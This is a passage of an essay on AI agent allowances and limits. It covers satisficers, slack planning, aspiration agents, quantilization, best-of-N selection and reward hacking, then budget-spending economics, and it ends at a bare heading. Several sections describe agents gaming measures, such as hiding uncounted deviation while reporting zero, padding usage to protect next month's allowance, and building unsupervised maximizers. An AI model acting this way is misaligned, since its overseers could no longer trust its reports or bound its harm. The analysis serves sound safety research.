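Some researchers doubt that a satisficer would remain one. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a target and is able to rewrite itself. If it has a strategy that reaches the target, it could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. Unless others punish it for being a maximizer, this does at least as well, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is also the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against such a rewrite, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

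One reader gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target.

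Other readers replied that Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she makes each choice separately. An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine and remain a satisficer. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave as a maximizer. That is true in Sally's case, where only the best strategy reaches the target. When several strategies reach it, the agent can still choose among them with its usual tie-breaking rule.

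Readers also asked why an agent that already expects to reach its target would change anything. Armstrong answered that rewriting itself into a maximizer would also count as an acceptable action. The agent is then indifferent to becoming a maximizer rather than wanting to become one, and its behavior again depends on how it breaks ties. Armstrong titled a 2015 follow-up *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

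Part of the disagreement was about definitions. An agent satisfied by an average of nine paperclips would accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number, whereas an agent whose utility is flat above nine would rather make nine for certain. One critic argued that the flat-utility agent has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that this agent is already a maximizer.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer without changing itself. One reader considered this the real problem, because building a maximizer is often a simple way to reach a target, and the new agent could keep running unsupervised after the first was satisfied. The migration agent could start a second agent and tell it to copy as many files as possible. The second agent would have reason to use all 100 points, even if the first agent's target was modest. A least-deviation rule would favour doing the work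 directly with 35 points, provided that the first agent's count included the second agent's changes.

### Exchanging the objective and the limit

The manager can also reverse the problem and ask for the smallest deviation that keeps the score close to the best achievable. In the worked example, the best score without a cap is 136. If the executor may score up to δ below that, its smallest possible deviation is 6 − √δ, for any δ up to 36.

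| Permitted loss of score | Loss used | Score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 136 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 135 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 132 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 2 |
| 36 | 36 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 36 | 100 | 0 |

To reduce deviation, the executor now gives up as much of the score as the manager allows. It leaves some of this permitted loss unused only when no deviation remains to remove. A permitted loss of 16 has the same result as a target of 120 with the least-deviation rule.

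Giving up the first point of score removes one unit of deviation, while removing the last two units lowers the score by 20 points. An unrestricted maximizer takes even shortcuts that add almost nothing to its score, so accepting a slightly lower score can prevent a lot of deviation.

The exchange probably suits the manager of the migration, who can count the missing files on Monday but may not notice a changed permission for months. But it doesn't fix a bad measure of deviation. Suppose the executor can also use the second kind of deviation from before, which nobody counts and which adds 2 to the score per unit, up to 10 units. If told to reach 120 with the least measured deviation, it will use all 10 uncounted units, reach 120 exactly, and report a deviation of zero.

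### Planning with slack

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) used this exchange in a planning method for agents that cause side effects their designers overlooked. The method is lexicographic, meaning it handles objectives in order of priority. The agent first works out how well it could do its task, then looks for the policy with the smallest penalty for side effects among those that do nearly as well. The permitted loss of expected reward is called slack.

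To apply the slack δ, the agent compares the actions available in each state. It keeps an action a only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where Q(s, a) is the total task reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, the maximum is over all available actions a′, and γ is the discount on later steps. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 10, the agent may lose up to 0.5 at each step. Losses of 0.5 at every step, discounted at that rate, add up to 10. Taken literally, the rule excludes a single detour that loses 3 all at once, although the total slack would cover it. An agent can therefore leave slack unused because of how the rule divides it up.

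Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The agent plans the task once with every action available and again without the actions that cause side effects. The slack is the difference in expected reward between the two plans, which in the worked example is 136 − 100 = 36. If the task is impossible without those actions, no amount of slack is enough and the user has to choose a figure.

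The method doesn't weigh a reduction in side effects against the reward given up to achieve it. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that it will use the full slack even for a minimal improvement. In their example, a slack of 25% of the best expected reward leaves a penalty of 3, and the agent would give up another 25% to remove that penalty.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulations on 15-by-15 grids. In one, an agent pushed a box to a goal as quickly as possible and could dirty a rug on the way. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving through puddles unless it slowed down. The agents had to learn the penalties for these side effects from simulated human feedback or from their own exploration. As the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount, the penalties tended to fall, while performance on the task itself changed only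 a little. The agents did worse when the description of their surroundings left out the type of floor, because they couldn't tell a rug from bare boards.

In these small problems, losing a little time produced a clear improvement. Saisubramanian and colleagues restricted the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The restriction makes sense because the agent puts the task first, so once the slack runs out, it will accept any amount of side effects to avoid losing more reward.

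### Agents that aim for a range

A satisficer still has a score for which higher is better. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents without such a score. The user instead specifies a range, called an aspiration, for one or more measured quantities. The project's example is an AI system that manages the climate and is told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. For an agent like this, overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. Armstrong's argument is therefore much weaker here, because turning into a maximizer would usually carry the agent past the top of its range.

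The main difficulty is keeping a long series of actions on course for the target range without maximizing anything along the way. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* by passing the aspiration from one step to the next. With a single quantity, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect to reach from its present state, and after each possible action.
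2. It picks one action freely. It shifts its aspiration as far as necessary to fit what that action makes possible, and shrinks it if it is too wide.
3. If the shifted aspiration is now too high or too low, the agent also picks an action that errs in the opposite direction. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the original range.
4. It takes the chosen action, sees what happens, and adjusts the aspiration to its new state.

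Suppose the migration agent aims to settle 60 of the last 100 files, and its chosen method could lead to an expected total from 40 to 80. The aim is halfway up that range. If a fast connection then makes 60 to 100 possible, the agent aims for 80, which is again halfway. If a slow connection leaves only 20 to 60 possible, it aims for 40. If the two connections are equally likely, the average aim is still 60.

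Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total will fall within the aspiration if the agent's model of the world is accurate, the aspiration is achievable, and the task has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The guarantee covers only the average. The agent in the example ends up with 40 or 80 files and never 60, although 60 was possible in both cases. A target average would even allow an executor to choose randomly between extremes. In the worked example, deviating by 4 with probability 0.625 and otherwise not at all gives an average score of exactly 120, but uses 2.5 units of deviation on average, when 2 would reach 120 for certain. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low.

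An aspiration can cover deviation as well as score. The manager could ask for a score of at least 120 and a deviation of at most 4, but every amount from 2 to 4 would again qualify. Dima and colleagues want the agent to use this freedom for safety. It could favour actions that a trusted policy would be likely to take, or avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimizing any such measure, because optimizing an imperfect measure is the problem they set out to avoid. Their agent instead chooses partly at random, giving safer-looking actions a higher probability. It will therefore usually deviate more than the least-deviation rule requires, but it is less likely to exploit errors in the measure.

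The published tests mostly concern whether the calculations are practical. Before it starts, the agent needs a few reference policies whose expected totals surround its aspiration. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities, d, from one to eight, and found that the agent had to try fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average. They also ran the agent on a 5-by-5 grid, where it ended inside its aspiration, but neither test measured side effects.

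*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), which describes an internship project under Heitzig, reports an earlier attempt to have agents learn this behaviour by trial and error. The method showed promise on simple repeated choices but did poorly in more complex settings. Early in training, the agents underestimated how much reward their actions would bring, so they started each episode with the actions that earned the most and overshot their targets. A simpler rule, which subtracts each reward from the remaining target, gave more stable results, partly because an agent that overshoots early can sometimes stop collecting rewards and recover. A migration agent that took unnecessary shortcuts on Saturday could slow down on Sunday, but it would already have used the points.

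## Quantilization: a limit that is always used up but bounds the harm

A satisficer may use much or little of its allowance, depending on which acceptable option it takes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted "base" policy, ranks that policy's actions by the proxy objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the base policy might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent would then be a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

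### Ten plans for the migration

Suppose the company's IT staff would follow one of ten migration plans, all equally likely. A quantilizer ranks the plans by how many files each would settle. With q = 0.2, it picks one of the top two at random, so the probability of each rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other eight drop to zero. With q = 1, it imitates the staff.

The cutoff can fall in the middle of a plan. With q = 0.25, the top quarter consists of two and a half plans, so the agent takes each of the first two with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and the third with the remaining 0.2. If β is the base policy and π the quantilizer's policy, then for every action a

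π(a) ≤ β(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy objective leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. The expected harm is then

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ β(a)c(a),

or at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base policy. If the staff do 0.2 units of harm on average and q is 0.1, the ceiling is 2.

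The agent can reach that ceiling. Suppose the top-ranked plan sets aside every file that looks like another and does 2 units of harm, while the other nine plans do none. The staff pick that plan one time in ten, so their average harm is 0.2 units. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks it and does 2 units of harm, which is the ceiling for that q. With q = 0.2, it picks the plan half the time and averages 1 unit, which is also the ceiling. If the harmful plan were ranked last, neither quantilizer would choose it. The manager doesn't need to know which plan is harmful or what harm it does, as long as the staff's average harm multiplied by 1/q is tolerable.

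### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. Ryan Carey (2019) restates the theorem and its proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The theorem assumes only that harm is never negative and that its average under the base policy is at most k. Among all policies guaranteed to have expected harm of at most k/q, however the harm is distributed across actions, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score.

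For example, if k = 0.2 and q = 0.2, the ceiling is 1. Suppose a policy gives the top plan a probability of 0.6, and that plan does 2 units of harm while the others do none. The staff's average harm could still be 0.2, but the policy's would be 1.2. Any policy that raises an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q can exceed the ceiling in the same way, so only policies within the ratio limit have the guarantee. The quantilizer is the highest-scoring policy within that limit. It gives the best action as much probability as the limit permits, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

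There is no guarantee for an action that the base policy would never take, because its harm could be enormous without affecting the average harm under that policy. Carey points out that this undermines a popular alternative, in which an agent picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. When the possible actions form a continuum, each one has zero probability under the base policy, so an agent that picks one could do unlimited harm.

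Excluding the very top of the ranking, where the proxy is least trustworthy, would lower the agent's score without lowering the ceiling on harm. If the agent sampled between the 85th and 95th percentiles, for example, those actions would also become ten times as likely. Excluding the top makes sense only if we know more about the harm than the theorem assumes, for instance that the proxy's errors grow quickly towards the top.

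### The ratio as an allowance

The last step of the proof treats the quantilizer as a maximizer that must keep the ratio π(a)/β(a) at or below 1/q. Calling this limit an allowance follows from the definition, though Carey's paper doesn't describe it that way. On this reading, the agent uses the full allowance on every action it might take, except the one at the cutoff. With q = 0.25, the first two plans reach the maximum ratio of 4, and the third reaches only 2.

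No action reaches the limit in one case, when the best action is itself the one at the cutoff. If the staff would choose the best plan 30% of the time and q is 0.2, for example, the agent always chooses that plan. This makes the plan 3.3 times as likely, although the limit permits 5 times. The limit therefore doesn't bind, as with the executor under a cap of 9.

A quantilizer uses up its allowance as fully as any other maximizer, but its allowance measures something different from the migration agent's 100 points. An agent that uses all 100 points can do any amount of harm through changes that the price list omits or underprices. The quantilizer's ratio limit covers every harm, listed or not, because it restricts how much more often anything can happen than it would have under the staff. The ceiling already assumes full use, so full use is no cause for alarm. A manager setting an allowance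 should therefore worry less about whether the executor will use it all than about whether a limit in that unit bounds every harm that matters.

A KL limit is a weaker safeguard than quantilization. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand action to at most 1%, whereas an agent with a comparable KL limit of ln 10 (about 2.3 nats) could raise it to about 43%.

The ratio is also hard to game by relabelling. A list of penalties leaves room for argument about what counts as a separate change, but splitting a plan into variants doesn't raise the limit on how often a quantilizer picks it. Suppose a clever agent fills the top of the ranking with a thousand trivial variants of one dangerous plan. If the staff would carry out some version of that plan once in a thousand migrations, the variants share that probability, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of them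 at most once in a hundred. The trick would work only if the agent could write the base policy. MIRI applies similar reasoning to agents that reach a target by building a maximizer. If doing so is very unlikely under the base policy, a quantilizer will seldom do it.

### How small to make q

A smaller q raises both the proxy score and the ceiling on harm. Suppose the base policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and its average harm, in the same units, is at most 0.5. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q, and the ceiling on harm is 0.5/q.

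| q | Average proxy score | Ceiling on harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1. Below that, the score rises slowly while the limit on harm rises much faster, so a manager who watches only the score sees steady improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes q as "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance" until a possibly sudden failure. If all the plans scored about the same, the agent would gain nothing by selecting among them, and imitating the staff would be best.

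Finding the best q requires an estimate of the base policy's harm, which is often unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. It takes the threshold as given and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust it from experience.

### Ten decisions in a row

The bound weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes one decision at a time. Suppose ten servers each hold a copy of the company's only signed lease. At each server, the staff would independently discard the copy one time in ten, and discarding it raises the agent's score. An agent that quantilizes at each server with q = 0.1 discards all ten copies. The chance of losing the lease rises from 10⁻¹⁰ under the staff to 1, a factor of 10¹⁰. If the agent instead quantilizes once over plans for all ten servers, with q = 0.1, the chance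 of any outcome rises by a factor of at most 10, so the chance of losing the lease is at most 10⁻⁹.

Separate choices are much less dangerous when their harms add up independently. If each discarded copy did one unit of harm whatever happened to the others, the staff would average 1 unit and the agent 10, the same factor of ten as for a single decision. The danger comes from harm that depends on a combination of choices. Taylor has described a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as software. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under a base policy that trades at random, but a long sequence of trades could encode a dangerous program that random trading would practically never produce.

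Choosing whole plans keeps the guarantee, but the agent scores lower than if it chose each action separately. Suppose that each of two decisions adds a score spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, so the total averages 1. An agent that picks from the top 12.5% of pairs of actions averages 1.67, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. If it picks from the top 12.5% at each decision separately, it averages 1.875, but some pairs become 64 times as likely. The loss in score grows with the number of decisions. If a factor of ten is spread evenly over ten decisions, each gets a factor of only about 1.26. That is equivalent to picking from the top 79% of actions (q = 0.79), which would hardly improve on the base policy. The agent would do better to use the factor of ten on the few decisions that affect its score most.

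Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, builds on a middle course for agents that act over many steps. It assumes that harm attaches to the states of the world the agent passes through and adds up over time. What matters is then how often the agent is in each state compared with how often the base policy would be. The agent maximizes

average reward − η · maxₛ Z_π(s)/Z_β(s),

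where Z(s) is the share of time spent in state s, with less weight on later steps, and η sets how heavily the largest ratio counts. This is a charge on the ratio instead of a cap, so the agent stops raising the ratio once a further increase would gain less reward than it costs. As with KL divergence, the best policy under the charge is also best under a cap set at its own ratio.

Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, which means that the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. But the problem itself can be very large. To protect the lease, the states have to record which copies remain, because only then is "all ten gone" a state that the staff almost never reach. Ten copies give 1,024 combinations, and the 40,000 files in the migration would give 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Recording only the current server would make the calculation easy but lose the protection.

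### Whether the base policy deserves trust

Every guarantee so far is relative to the base policy, and *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. If the staff cause 50 units of harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause 500. Rare disasters are a particular problem because a company can't estimate their frequency from experience. If the staff cause a disaster in one of every million migrations, the agent may cause one in every 100,000, and a few thousand uneventful migrations would be too few to tell the two rates apart.

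The base policy also has to produce good enough plans some of the time. If only one staff plan in a million would finish the migration by Monday, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to finish reliably, which allows up to a million times the harm the staff would cause. Random commands to a robot would make an even worse base policy, since almost none of them would make it do anything useful. If every high-scoring plan is harmful, the proxy is at fault, and no choice of q will yield a plan that is both good and safe.

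Today the obvious base policy is a language model that imitates people. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) argues that using one can forfeit the formal guarantee that bounds harm relative to ordinary human actions. Jermyn also warns that the agent may sample what very capable agents would do, including misaligned ones. Quantilizing also brings little benefit for the computing power it takes. Reaching the top thousandth by trial takes about 1,000 samples, and narrows the options only as much as halving them ten times. Jermyn suspected that developers would get more from a larger model trained for longer.

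One reader replied that quantilization is meant to be safer than a system that searches directly for the best action, not to make imitative models safer. It is meant for cases where the imitated behaviour is safe and the task needs little selection. That seems right, but it limits the method to work that people can already do fairly well.

### The comparison with a maximizer of few words

A post listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization* index equates a quantilizer with a maximizer that can output only a few bits. If q is 2⁻ⁿ, about one in 2ⁿ randomly drawn plans falls in the top fraction q. A maximizer could go down a fixed list of random plans and output the position of the first one in that fraction, which takes about n bits. So a maximizer with slightly more than n bits of output can score at least as well as the quantilizer.

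Conversely, if random plans often begin with a short instruction and continue with irrelevant detail, then any plan that takes n bits to describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well as the best of these short plans. The post concludes that quantilization fails, because safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it.

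How tightly the system is restricted depends on what the random plans are. If they are arbitrary sequences of actions, q must be tiny to be useful, and the equivalent maximizer then has enough bits to specify a clever and dangerous plan. If they are plans the staff might have made and q is 0.25, the maximizer has only two bits, enough to choose one of four staff plans, which severely restricts even a very capable system.

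Equal scores also don't imply equal harm. A maximizer with a fixed list picks the same plan every time, however rarely the staff would have chosen it, so the ratio of its probability of choosing that plan to theirs can exceed any limit. The quantilizer instead spreads its choice over the whole top fraction. If a fresh list is drawn for each task, the maximizer's ratio is limited again, because it can only choose a plan that is in the draw.

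### Harms that benefits conceal

The theorem's assumption that harm is never negative rules out hidden benefits, and Carey worked out what happens without it. Suppose that an action can also do good that the proxy misses, up to an amount b. The ceiling on expected net harm rises from k/q to

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

Suppose nine of the ten plans each bring a hidden benefit of 1 unit and the top-ranked plan does 11 units of harm. The staff's average net harm is still (11 − 9)/10 = 0.2 units. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 now does 11 units of harm instead of 2, because it picks only the top-ranked plan and loses the benefits of the other nine, which had offset that harm in the average.

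If hidden benefits have no upper limit, they can offset unlimited harm in the staff's average, and Carey proves that only exact imitation then has a guarantee. Taylor worried about this for agents whose ordinary actions have large and lasting consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out. If hidden benefits are unlimited but the harm from any action is capped, either imitating the staff or maximizing outright has a better guarantee than anything in between.

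The migration probably suits quantilization better than most jobs an AI might do. An unusual way of copying files can lose a contract or stop the payroll, but it is unlikely to bring the company a large unexpected benefit. An unusual approach is more likely to bring such a benefit in a research programme, where rare successes may justify many ordinary failures.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. People recorded themselves playing Mountain Car, in which a car must climb out of a valley (901 recordings), Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot (3,835), and Video Pinball (380). To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. For each task, Carey compared quantilizers at four values of q, from 0.5 down to 0.01,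 with plain imitation and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

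In all three tasks the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true score, and the quantilizers earned a higher true score. But imitation alone also did better than the maximizer, and selecting the better recordings clearly helped only in Hopper. This pattern doesn't match the theory, since the guarantee applied only in pinball. In that task, a smaller q did not clearly raise even the proxy reward.

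The guarantee assumes that the agent can sample from the base policy itself, whereas these agents had only recordings of it and networks that imitated those recordings imperfectly. The number of recordings may explain part of the result. At q = 0.01, the agent had about 38 to learn from in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The experiments date from 2019 and used small networks, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent could quantilize with a modern language model as its base policy.

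### Best-of-N sampling

Developers use something close to a quantilizer, although LessWrong describes the quantilizer itself as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the base model. Choosing the best of ten can therefore cause at most ten times the base model's harm, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

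Best-of-N sampling leaves some of this ratio unused. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.9 times as likely, and only answers at the very top become nearly ten times as likely. The average score is 90.9, compared with 95 for the quantilizer, so best-of-N performs worse on average but has the same worst-case bound. A developer who wanted the quantilizer's result could draw several hundred answers and choose at random from the best tenth.

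Research on best-of-N sampling has focused on what happens as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem on when reward hacking becomes inevitable and characterizes a hacking threshold, beyond which further selection makes the true result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to reward models that are accurate only for typical answers. It proposes lowering the scores of answers that seem atypical and then selecting as usual, which corrects the ranking but does not limit how hard the agent selects from it.

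*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots from images and instructions. As N increased, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. The study then fixed N at 75 and tried a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher-scoring ones. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions each, no single degree of softness was best for both completing the task safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the study calls the improvement modest.

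The ratio limit allows results like these. If one candidate in a hundred breaks a safety rule, a batch of 75 contains at least one such candidate about 53% of the time. A score that wrongly favours those candidates could raise the rate of violations from 1% to about 53% in a single choice. If a robot makes a new choice at every step, the ratio multiplies each time.

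## Why organizations spend their budgets in full

A public body that spends the last of its budget in the final week of the year may gain little from that spending. It may have saved the money for an emergency that never came, or feared that a surplus would shrink its next budget. Its staff may also have found more to do because the money was available. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of spending, and not all of them apply to an AI agent.

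### Money that expires

Suppose an agency has $55 million for the year. It spends $1 million a week on planned projects, which are worth $1.50 to the public per dollar, and holds back $3 million for emergencies. An emergency comes in half of all years, and each dollar spent on it is worth $3. In a quiet year, the agency can find only poor projects at short notice, worth 60 cents per dollar. On average, a dollar held back is worth

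0.5 × $3 + 0.5 × $0.60 = $1.80,

which is more than a planned project would return, so the agency is right to keep a reserve. But if unspent money goes back to the Treasury, the agency will spend $4 million in the last week of every quiet year, four times the usual amount. Three quarters of it will go to projects worth less than they cost.

The economists Liebman and Mahoney tested this reasoning on US federal government purchases in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017). Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it. The data covered 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014). The last week accounted for 8.7% of the year's spending, compared with 1.9% if spending had been spread evenly.

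Agencies might have good reasons to sign contracts late, so a rush at the end of the year doesn't prove waste. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion, that the agencies' own chief information officers had rated. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that 26% of the projects from the last week of the year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% of the rest. The ratings can't show whether the agencies picked worse projects or only prepared them more hastily, but an expiring budget could cause either.

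The evidence on quality covers only IT, which made up 12% of contract spending. Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Spending and Government Waste*, used publicly available data to compare US federal spending at the end of the year with spending at other times, and found no obvious sign that year-end spending was worse. They added that better data might settle the matter. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, write that the year-end rush has appeared in a number of countries, and they study purchasing in Ukraine.

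### A department that could keep its money

If expiry causes the rush, agencies that can keep unspent money should not rush to spend it. Since 1992, the US Justice Department has been allowed to carry over up to 4% of its annual funds for IT and related projects. NBER reports that the department spent 9.3% of its other money in the last week of the year, but only 3.4% of its IT money. The department's habits and the nature of IT don't easily explain the difference, because the department rushed its other spending and other agencies rushed their IT spending. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 rated IT projects came from the last week of a year. That project had the highest rating.

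Liebman and Mahoney's 2013 draft estimated the benefit of carry-over at up to 13%, meaning that Congress could get the same value by giving an agency as little as 87 cents instead of a dollar and letting it keep what it didn't spend. The estimate came from a model fitted to the spending data, not from observing agencies that gained the right to carry money over. The abstract of the 2017 version repeats the 4.9 figure and mentions an analysis of carry-over, but gives no estimate of the benefit, so the 13% is safer to treat as a draft result. The finding on quality changed little. In the draft, projects from the last week were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to score below the central value, and according to the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, the odds of a lower score rose at least 2.3 times.

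The draft's model also suggested that a limited right to carry money over would provide about 90% of the benefit, even if it lasted only three months or applied only half the time. In the example, three months might be long enough for the agency to replace a hurried purchase with a planned one.

Carry-over works only if agencies trust Congress to honor it. According to Chicago Booth Review (2013), Liebman and Mahoney wanted Congress to promise not to take the savings for other purposes or cut later budgets because of them. Without those promises, an agency would do better to spend the money at once. Liebman and Mahoney also acknowledged that carry-over would weaken Congress's control over agencies and might encourage staff to put off decisions.

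### Sick leave under two pension systems

Federal employees in the United States receive 13 days of sick leave a year and can carry over all unused days. Until October 2009, the value of those days at retirement depended on when the employee was hired. Most employees hired before 1984 belonged to an older pension system that counted unused leave as extra time worked, while most of those hired later got nothing for it. For someone in the older system retiring on $50,000 after 30 years, an unused year of leave added about $1,000 a year to the pension.

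In *Sick Leave*, a report for Congress, Copeland (2009) compared the two groups using payroll records for more than 500,000 employees, mostly in the Defense Department. The table gives the average hours of sick leave that white-collar staff used in the year to May 2004. Each row also includes the people in the row above.

| Distance from retirement | Unused leave counted | Unused leave lost |
|---|---|---|
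| Eligible to retire | 89 | 119 |
| Eligible or within two years | 84 | 105 |
| Eligible or within five years | 85 | 89 |

Both groups could carry over every unused day, so their incentives differed only at the end of their careers, which is where most of the gap appears. Carry-over had postponed the rush to use those days until the last year of work. Employees who got no credit for unused days then used them up, much as agencies spend what is left of their budgets in the last week of the budget year.

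The groups also differed in age and length of service. The government's personnel office found a similar gap of 20 hours among staff eligible to retire in 2005 and 2006, but doubted that the pension rule explained all of it. However, a study of prison staff found that those without the credit used more leave even after accounting for age, education, and other characteristics. An earlier rule change is also consistent with the credit having an effect. Before 1969, employees in the older system lost their unused leave too, and people who retired took an average of 40 days' sick leave in their final year. After Congress introduced the credit, the average balance at retirement rose from 642 hours in 1968 to 884 in 1984.

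Paying people for unused allowance, as the credit does, can cost more than the waste it prevents. The personnel office estimated that the additional sick leave cost $68 million a year in lost work, and that extending the credit to everyone would cost $317 million a year. Much of that money would pay for days that employees would have left unused anyway. Copeland questioned some of the office's data and noted that the office had not explained these estimates in detail. Congress still extended the credit, at half value until the end of 2013 and at full value after that.

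### When this year's use sets next year's limit

An agency may also fear that Congress will read unspent money as a sign that its budget is too big. The money would then be worth spending even on something useless. The migration agent faces the same incentive if each month's allowance for moving an office is whatever it used the month before. Suppose it has twelve offices to move. The first is easy, and the agent needs only 60 of its 100 points. If it stops there, it will have only 60 points a month for the other eleven offices. If those are harder, and each missing point means settling half a file less, the agent will lose

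40 × 0.5 × 11 = 220 files

over the year. It can avoid the loss by renaming forty files for no reason. In the eleventh month, leaving 40 points unused would cost it only 20 files, and in the twelfth nothing. Padding of this kind should therefore be heaviest in the early months, whereas an expiring budget can cause a rush at the end of every year.

Economists call this the ratchet effect and have mostly studied it where the limit is a production target. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. In its model, a firm chooses its output over several periods, under uncertainty, while an explicit rule adjusts its target to past results. The firm must weigh a larger reward now against harder targets later.

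Suppose a factory earns $1 for every unit it makes above its target, and each year the planner moves the target halfway towards the latest output. One extra unit this year earns $1 but raises next year's target by 0.5 units, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. These increases add up to one unit, so the factory eventually loses the whole dollar. If it values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, the later losses are worth 82 cents today, leaving only 18 cents of the reward. The factory will therefore hold back output, just as the migration agent wastes points, to distort the figure that its next limit depends on.

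Experiments confirm that people respond to such rules, but how strongly they respond depends on the setting. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether it favoured the firms or the workers. The effect is harder to measure in real companies. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, argue that earlier tests could find the effect where it did not exist, and propose a better way to test for it among senior managers.

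*Curbing the Splurge in Year-End Federal Government Spending* notes that anecdotes about government agencies spending to protect their future funds are widespread but that evidence about their motives is much scarcer. The Justice Department's experience suggests that the expiry of funds may matter more than the fear of future cuts. Once the department could keep its unspent IT money, it spread its spending more evenly, even though Congress could have treated the unspent money as a sign that the department needed less.

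### Parkinson's law

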